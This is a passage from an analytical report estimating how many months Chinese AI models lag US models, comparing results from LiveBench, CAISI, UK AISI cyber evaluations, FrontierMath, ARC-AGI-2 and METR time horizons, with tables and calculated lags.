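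The Intelligence Index gives reason for caution because its percentage gap widened while Bloomberg's was shrinking. Its best Chinese score went from about 7 per cent below the US frontier in late July to 17 per cent below in early September (calculated).

### Can the LiveBench gap be converted into months?

LiveBench scores from the start of 2026 show that a percentage gap is a poor guide to how many months one model trails another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 74.12, a gap of 2.7 per cent, which is almost the same as DeepSeek's gap in October. But GPT-5.2, the lower-scoring model, was released 17 days after Claude Opus 4.5.

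Measuring a lag requires earlier US scores on the same questions, which the table White and colleagues published in late 2024 includes. The best Chinese model in the table was Step-2, a November 2024 model from the Shanghai company StepFun. It scored 55.1. The first US model to reach that level was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 20 June 2024 and which scored 58.2. China was about five months behind (calculated), slightly less than the six months the ECI gives for the same time.

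The score gap was 15 per cent because OpenAI's o1-preview led with 64.7. Without it, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have led with 58.5, and the gap would have been 6 per cent, but the lag would still have been five months. Bloomberg reported the same two gaps, 15 per cent for early 2026 and 6 per cent for June, so that fall doesn't necessarily mean the lag shortened.

The same calculation for October 2026 would require the date a US model first scored 81.1 on LiveBench's current questions. Neither the percentage nor DeepSeek's sixth place gives that date. The five models above it could have been a few weeks old or most of a year old.

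China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg's 3 per cent figure alongside a remark by Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, that China's lag had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. Zhang described this as about one generation of models. He didn't name a test or the models he was comparing, so his estimate is not a conversion of Bloomberg's figure and can't be checked against it.

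## Government evaluators in the United States and Britain

The US and British governments also test Chinese models, and both have stated the lag in months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. On the Intelligence Index, the same model trailed by less than three months, and the US government has an interest in American companies being ahead. However, Epoch AI's scores place the model where CAISI did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found lags of about four to seven months, but it tested only cybersecurity.

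### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered topics such as security and censorship.

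The best US model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks. NIST didn't convert this lead into months. The evaluation also covered only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and Alibaba was ahead of it in Epoch AI's scores at the time.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November and published the results in December. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

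| Field | Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Knowledge | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
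| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It didn't describe any of these eight tests as unpublished, and it again didn't state the lag in months.

The scores do set a minimum lag in some fields. Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on both cybersecurity tests and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults. Opus 4 came out 168 days before Kimi, so the lag on those tests was at least 5.5 months (calculated). In mathematics, Kimi beat Opus 4 on both tests and GPT-5 on one of them. A single lag figure for Kimi would not show this difference of several months between fields.

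### The tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields. Two were held-out tests. One is PortBench, which CAISI built, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The last row of the table gives CAISI's combined score.

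| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
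| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All fields | Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. The cybersecurity score is less reliable than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

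In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three tests and tied with GPT-5.5 on one. The tests are small, with 30, 55 and 58 contest problems for advanced high-school students. The best models solve nearly all of them, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's model would keep up with US models on harder problems.

### How CAISI reached eight months

CAISI's combined score comes from item response theory, like the ECI. The formula is

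p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where p_ij is the chance that model i solves task j, θ_i is the model's capability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. It differs from Epoch AI's formula in two ways. CAISI fits it to individual tasks and not to a model's average on each test, and it leaves out the slope, so the chance of success rises equally fast with capability on every task.

CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 tests. It weighted the five fields equally and divided each field's weight equally among its tests. For the nine tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro took, the two held-out tests would together get 30 per cent of the weight (calculated). ARC-AGI-2 would get 20 per cent, because it was the only test of abstract reasoning, and PortBench would get 10 per cent.

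On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds are about three times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5, which leads DeepSeek's model by 460 points, should succeed 93 per cent of the time (calculated).

CAISI then plotted the scores against release dates and fitted a straight trend line to each country's record-setting models. It doesn't explain how it got from the chart to a number of months. It may have looked for the US model with a similar score, GPT-5, which OpenAI released 260 days before DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would make the lag 8.5 months (calculated). CAISI also wrote that the US frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which sounds more like the distance between the two trend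 lines. Both methods are consistent with its estimate of "about 8 months".

Four of the tests also appear in the December table with a score for GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 on all four, so the match between the two models isn't obvious from the individual tests.

| Test | GPT-5, December 2025 report | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
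| GPQA | 86.9% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |

CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, particularly for the software test, where scores depend heavily on the tools and budget a model gets. But if the scores are roughly comparable, the other tests must have lowered DeepSeek's overall result to GPT-5's level. The most likely ones are ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where DeepSeek was furthest behind the best US models.

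### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, then two to three months old, and GPT-5.4, then just under two months old (ages calculated). CAISI found V4 Pro roughly level with the leading US models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but clearly behind them on tests from CAISI's own suite that DeepSeek had left out.

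CAISI's scores support DeepSeek's claim for part of the suite. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 or within a point of it on five of the nine tests, all five in science and mathematics. It was five points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 14 to 17 points behind on the other three. A developer that reports mostly science, mathematics and familiar coding tests could therefore honestly claim a two-month lag even if the lag on a broader suite is eight months.

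### GLM-5.2 and the changed suite

Two months after the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall capabilities and to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyber capabilities. CAISI didn't state a lag, but the release dates imply lags of 6.1 months overall and 4.3 months for cybersecurity (calculated).

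The test scores don't support reading the drop from 8.5 months in April to 6.1 in June as rapid catching up. On seven of the eight tests reported for both models, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro, including PortBench, where it trailed by 41.7 per cent to 43.8. It was clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39.3 per cent against DeepSeek's estimated 32. Despite these similar scores, CAISI matched DeepSeek with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5.

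CAISI's test suite changed between the two evaluations. The results table for GLM-5.2 omits ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest tests, and adds ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't take. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Because the two models' scores differed so little on the shared tests, the shorter lag is probably due more to these changes than to a better model.

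Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Does CAISI's position bias the result?

CAISI answers to a government that wants a particular result. It is the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. The press repeated the label "adversary AI" from the same announcement, for example in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). An agency in this position could please its superiors without falsifying a score, by choosing tests and weights that favour US models.

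However, US officials don't always benefit from a large gap. In a November 2026 report recommending action against Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons for their spread in the US economy. The case for action is stronger if Chinese models are capable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes people in Washington who would be more comfortable slowing AI development if the US lead were larger, though none could say how large it had to be. Political pressure could push CAISI's estimate in either direction, so its motives are little help in judging whether the estimate is too high or too low.

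CAISI committed to its test suite before seeing the scores and included held-out tests, which developers can't train on. Both facts help answer the charge that it picked its tests to suit the result. The early commitment prevented CAISI from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, but the suite could still have favoured US models from the start. Keeping PortBench private so that developers can't train on it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

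Held-out tests produced larger gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, but by an average of only 1.4 points (calculated) on the seven other tests. The difference could arise because DeepSeek trained on public questions or because the held-out tests are harder. Results on the two software tests suggest that difficulty explains at least part of it.

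| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Difference (points, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 34 |

The Chinese models do much worse on the private test than on the public one, but so does GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller US model with almost the same scores. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by eight points on the public test and by less than one on PortBench. If a large gap between the tests proved that a developer had trained on public questions, it would count against some US models too. The held-out tests are a good reason to trust CAISI's suite over DeepSeek's selection, but they don't show that Chinese developers overfit more than American ones.

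A better check on CAISI's estimate is to compare it with estimates from outside government. The table compares four estimates of how many months DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed US models on its launch day, all calculated from release dates.

| Source of the scores | US model at a similar level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's selection of tests | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 |
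| CAISI | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| ECI, September 2026 edition | GPT-5 | 8.5 |

Epoch AI, which isn't part of any government and uses a different, larger collection of tests, scores DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 less than a point apart. I think this is the strongest reason to take CAISI's estimate for this model seriously. The lag is shorter on the Intelligence Index. Even if GPT-5.2, which scores about half a point below DeepSeek V4 Pro on that index, counted as a match, the lag would be 4.4 months, about half of CAISI's figure.

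CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both rated Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, higher. Under Epoch AI's strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was 5.1 months behind US models at launch. Using DeepSeek's eight-month lag as the lag between the two countries may therefore overstate the gap by about three months.

### Did CAISI find a widening gap?

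The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the DeepSeek evaluation as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. That would conflict with Artificial Analysis's finding that the gap between open-weight and closed models held steady in 2025.

In its written findings, CAISI describes a US lead that tends to be roughly eight months, which sounds stable, and doesn't mention a widening gap. The 2025 evaluations gave no lag to compare this with, so the idea that the gap is widening has to come from the trend lines. If the Chinese line is flatter than the American one, the lag grows every month, and "about 8 months" is the lag at only one point on the chart.

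CAISI has not published enough evidence to support such a trend. A straight line through a few record-setting models can change noticeably when one more is added, and the next Chinese model that CAISI assessed had a shorter lag than DeepSeek's. Because the tests changed, that shorter lag is equally poor evidence that Chinese models were catching up. CAISI and Artificial Analysis clearly disagree about the size of the gap in spring 2026, but their published results don't show that they disagree about whether it was growing or shrinking.

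### Britain's cybersecurity tests

UK AISI has tested the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It gave results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered candidates for the best open-weight model on cybersecurity when they came out.

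Most of the evaluation consists of 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or working out how a piece of software functions. UK AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Experience required | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years | 25 |
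| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model gets five attempts at every task, with a limit on how much text it can process per attempt. The full suite has 96 tasks, but UK AISI used the 70 that allow a comparison with older models. In a repeat of the test with all 96 tasks and a limit twenty times as high, the two models matched the same closed models as before.

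The other part uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack on its own. The main range is a corporate network with about 20 hosts, and the attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI ran each model ten times and recorded the average number of steps completed.

To measure the lag, UK AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and counted the months between their releases. It didn't give a statistical rule for "about as well". The lags in the table are calculated from the release dates.

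| Open-weight model | Match on the short tasks | Lag (months) | Match on the cyber range | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 6.8 |

GLM-5.2's results gave UK AISI its headline estimate of four to seven months. On the cyber range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already almost seven months old and hadn't been at the cyber frontier when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore longer than the headline estimate suggests. UK AISI treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence, partly because there are fewer of them. A model with the necessary cyber skills may also get stuck because it can't sustain a long plan.

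For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests. The later lag of four to seven months is a real improvement, but it is based on only two models, so one strong release makes a large difference. It is also weak evidence of how far open-weight models trail the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever seen. Neither of the two open-weight models had come close to matching them, and UK AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will.

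UK AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the cyber results. GLM-5.2 is an example. Both institutes matched its cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, so they agree on its cyber lag at launch, but CAISI matched its overall ability to that of a model two months older. UK AISI added that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it hadn't tuned its set-up to get the best out of them.

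### Kimi K3 and later cyber results

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the strongest US models but does not give a lag in months.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Average of the most cyber-capable US models |
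|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average steps completed on the 32-step range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe level on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The top US models reached it on an average of 20 tasks, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 finished the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two best US models finished it six and seven times.

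In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 84 days before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's lag on this test was at least 2.8 months (calculated). This minimum is approximate because scores differ between the reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in that report and 24 per cent in the joint one. UK AISI and CAISI also warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability rests on this single test and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

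Both institutes tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that a refusal wouldn't be mistaken for inability. Ordinary customers can't switch these safeguards off, which may be one reason a commercial test in November reached the opposite result. For that test, the Israeli company A Security built new web applications with planted weaknesses, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the weaknesses in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Both matched or beat all five models tested from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The comparison didn't include Anthropic's models, and A Security tested every model as part of its own product, which may suit some models better than others. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese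 models always fall behind on questions they haven't seen.

Lags on cyber tests will be harder to interpret from October 2026, because Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's internal test, which nobody else has verified, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5. A lag measured on the released model would include this 9.5-point difference, even though Moonshot had already built the stronger version.

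## Mathematics, puzzles and long tasks

Three held-out tests measure very different skills. FrontierMath covers hard mathematics, ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and the third consists of computer tasks that take people minutes or hours. Most of the Chinese models tested on them since the end of 2024 were about five to seven months behind US models at launch. That is longer than their usual lag on the Intelligence Index but similar to their lag on the ECI. One study compared public and held-out tests and found that the lag was almost twice as long on the held-out ones. This difference doesn't prove that Chinese developers had trained on the public questions.

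### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. According to Our World in Data, Tiers 1 to 3 have 300 problems, Tier 4 has 50 harder ones, and only 12 problems are public. A model can run Python code while it works. It gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a partly correct one.

Around January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Tiers 1 to 3. This matches the average lag it found for Chinese models on the ECI, its general index. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 scored above zero on Tier 4, with about 2 per cent, or one problem out of 50 (calculated), which is too little to base a lag on. scaling01 noted that in July 2026 Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

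Chinese models look much closer to US models on public mathematics contests, such as the one in CAISI's suite where Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5. FrontierMath is both secret and harder than these contests, so either difference could explain the longer lag there. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to problems from it, which could favour its models and make the Chinese lag look longer.

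### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. The organisers score commercial models on a "semi-private" set of tasks, which isn't public but passes through the companies' servers during testing.

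Kimi K2.5 had the best Chinese score in early March 2026, at 12 per cent, according to Blockchain News. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored 5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 37.6 per cent by December 2025, according to ARC Prize. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, was the first US model to beat Kimi K2.5's score, so Kimi K2.5 launched 6.6 months behind (calculated).

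The lower scores are harder to convert into months. Grok 4 also beat GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which gives minimum lags of 7.1 and 4.8 months, but an older US model may have beaten them too, which would make the lags longer. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists 4 per cent for a preview of o3 from December 2024, the same score as DeepSeek-V3.2. If that preview counts as a release, DeepSeek's lag was 11.4 months (calculated). It also lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's o1 at 1.3 per cent, but scores that close to zero are weak evidence of which model is better.

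DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, did much better. It scored 46 per cent in CAISI's evaluation, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so its calculated lag was 2.6 to 5.0 months.

This estimate mixes two test set-ups. A reader of Ihle's *How far behind are open models* pointed out that Opus 4.6 scored about 69 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent in ARC Prize's testing, both about six points higher than in CAISI's. Adding six points to DeepSeek's score would still leave it between the scores of the two Claude models.

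How models compare depends a lot on the choice of test. DeepSeek-R1-0528 tied with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Intelligence Index in mid-2025, but it scored lower on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reports scores of 21.2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-0528, 33.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.8 for o3.

### Long tasks

METR, a Californian nonprofit, tests how well AI models work on their own. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people need. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which this chance is 50 per cent.

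The table uses horizons from the first version of METR's measure. Each lag is calculated from the first US model with at least the same horizon.

| Chinese model | Released | Time horizon | First US model to reach it | Lag at launch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 2 minutes | GPT-4 | about 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 5 minutes | GPT-4 | about 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 |
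| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 32 minutes | o1 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 58 minutes | o3 | 6.7 |

The drop after the Qwen models is large, but the three later lags differ by less than a month and a half. They also depend on some close results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, two minutes shorter than Kimi K2 Thinking's. If Claude's result counted as a match, Kimi's lag would be 8.4 months.

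METR's own early estimates are similar. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put open-weight models level with the best models of six months earlier, and its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put the lag at seven months. However, R1's individual results suggest that its lag varied considerably by type of task. On general tasks, R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, which was 4.3 months old when DeepSeek released R1. On AI research tasks, it did about as well as GPT-4o, which was 8.3 months old (both ages calculated). The table omits R1 because METR measured its 35-minute horizon on an earlier selection of tasks, on which DeepSeek-V3's horizon was 33 minutes rather than 18.

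There is no comparable figure for the Chinese models of 2026. Kimi K2 Thinking is the last Chinese model in METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the set of 170 tasks with one of 228. louismegatron pointed out in *louismegatron's Shortform* that no Chinese model has a score on the new version.

### Are these lags longer than on the indexes?

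The table compares the same models' lags at launch on a held-out test, the ECI and the Intelligence Index. ECI lags are counted from the first US model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb gives the Intelligence Index lag for DeepSeek-V3, and the other lags are calculated.

| Chinese model | Held-out test | Lag on held-out test (months) | ECI (months) | Intelligence Index (months) |
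|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Time horizon | 6.2 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Time horizon | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Time horizon | 6.7 | 6.7 | at least 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | at least 4.8 | 7.5 | about 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 6.6 | 5.7 | – |
| GLM-5 | ARC-AGI-2 | at least 7.1 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.6–5.0 | 8.5 | 2.6 |

The held-out tests don't consistently give longer lags than the ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was at least three months shorter on ARC-AGI-2 than on the ECI. But the ECI isn't purely a measure of public tests, because it includes ARC-AGI and other held-out tests. The contrast with the Intelligence Index is clearer for R1-0528 and GLM-5, whose lags were more than twice as long on the held-out tests, but DeepSeek-V3's lag was shorter on them.

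### Public and held-out tests side by side

Ihle analysed nine public benchmarks and eight private ones separately. The private ones include FrontierMath, both versions of ARC-AGI, METR's time horizons and his own WeirdML. He estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. From July 2024 onwards, the results were essentially the same when the analysis included only Chinese open-weight models.

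For most tests, Ihle set a threshold at every 5 per cent of the score and recorded when a closed model first passed each one. The lag is the time from then until an open-weight model passed the same threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later.

This method can give longer lags than those in the table above, because a new open-weight model often passes several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. In Ihle's data, one of Kimi K2.5's lags on ARC-AGI-2 is about ten months, although a US model had first beaten its actual score only 6.6 months earlier. Ihle used the same method for public and private tests, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference between their lags.

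Who ran the tests might explain some of the difference between the public and private scores. Epoch AI ran three of the nine public tests, but the other six use at least some scores from developers or outside contributors. A developer that reports its own score can choose settings that suit its model, so the model may appear to catch up sooner even if it wasn't trained on the questions. The private scores come from the organisations that run the tests.

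The two groups also test different things. The public tests are mostly exams, mathematics contests and coding, while many of the private ones use puzzles or unfamiliar tasks. All three benchmarks that Ihle classed as reasoning tests are private. Chinese models might do worse on them even if the questions were public, because the tasks are unusual.

Some private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Ihle notes that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and the exposure of ARC-AGI tasks through commercial services could both have raised closed models' scores. Inflated scores would make US models appear to have passed a threshold earlier than they did.

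### Tuning to public tests

If Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than US developers do, Chinese scores should fall further when new questions of the same kind and difficulty replace the public ones. In early 2025, METR tested DeepSeek-V3 this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using paraphrased versions and 18 unpublished questions from the test's makers. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on the paraphrased questions as on the originals, and about 10 per cent better on the unpublished ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

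This is good evidence that DeepSeek-V3 hadn't simply memorised the answers. It is weaker evidence against tuning in general, because a model trained on many similar science questions would do well on all three versions. The unpublished set also has only 18 questions, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points (calculated) for a model that gets 60 per cent right, so METR could have missed a moderate drop. The check covers only one Chinese model, released before Chinese and US scores came closest on the Intelligence Index.

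CAISI also found larger gaps on its unpublished tests than on its public ones, but a small US model fell behind on the software test by about as much as the Chinese models did.

### Hosting, set-up and computing power

Chinese models could also do worse on private tests because of where they run. A tester who wants to keep questions secret may avoid the developer's own service and use an outside host that promises not to store them. METR requires this for open models, and according to Ihle, Epoch AI does the same for FrontierMath. Bugs at an outside host can lower a model's scores without the tester noticing. If hosting were the main cause, the lag should mostly disappear when testers run the model properly on their own machines. CAISI did that with DeepSeek V4 Pro and still found a lag of about eight months. Hosting could still have affected individual results in other tests.

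Differences in test set-up should matter most for long tasks, where a model needs a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR's basic program worked for most leading models but not for DeepSeek-V3, which did better with a more elaborate one. METR spent less time adapting the set-up to DeepSeek-V3 than to other models, though it doubted that more work would have changed the result much. Less than a week of adjustments noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks. Some of the lag on long tasks may therefore come from the set-up. The set-up is a poor explanation for Kimi K2.5's result on ARC-AGI-2, because the puzzles don't require using software tools over many steps.

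The remaining explanation is that Chinese models use less computing power per answer. On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K2.5 cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20, but these prices don't show how much computing each model used, because Chinese developers also charge less for the same amount of text. If computing were the main limit, more of it should close most of the gap. louismegatron argues that running a Chinese model twice often matches a leading US model on METR's tasks. Two independent attempts would raise a 40 per cent chance of success to 64 per cent (calculated).

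But repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes solves the task and someone can recognise the successful attempt. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If Chinese models have a similar pattern, a second attempt would help on only some of the tasks. More computing did help R1 on METR's AI research tasks, but it needed 16 hours to do about as well as the US model o1 did in one.

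Chinese models do not always use fewer tokens (pieces of text) than US models. METR found that R1 often wasted its budget on long, repetitive reasoning. thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores came from runs at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than the leading US models did in similar tests.

None of these rival explanations accounts for the whole pattern, and tuning remains plausible if it means practising familiar kinds of task rather than memorising answers. Keeping the test secret offers only limited protection against that. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers can train on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems like METR's without seeing the test, and that OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex models at those skills. Only 14 of METR's tasks are of the length the essay considers most relevant, so one or two more successes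 can noticeably raise a model's horizon. A long Chinese lag on such a test could partly reflect US developers' earlier focus on that kind of work, and could shrink quickly once Chinese developers turn to it. DeepSeek's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 4 per cent with V3.2 to 46 per cent with V4 Pro in under five months, though a general improvement in reasoning could also explain the jump.

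## Kimi K3 in July 2026: one release on every measure

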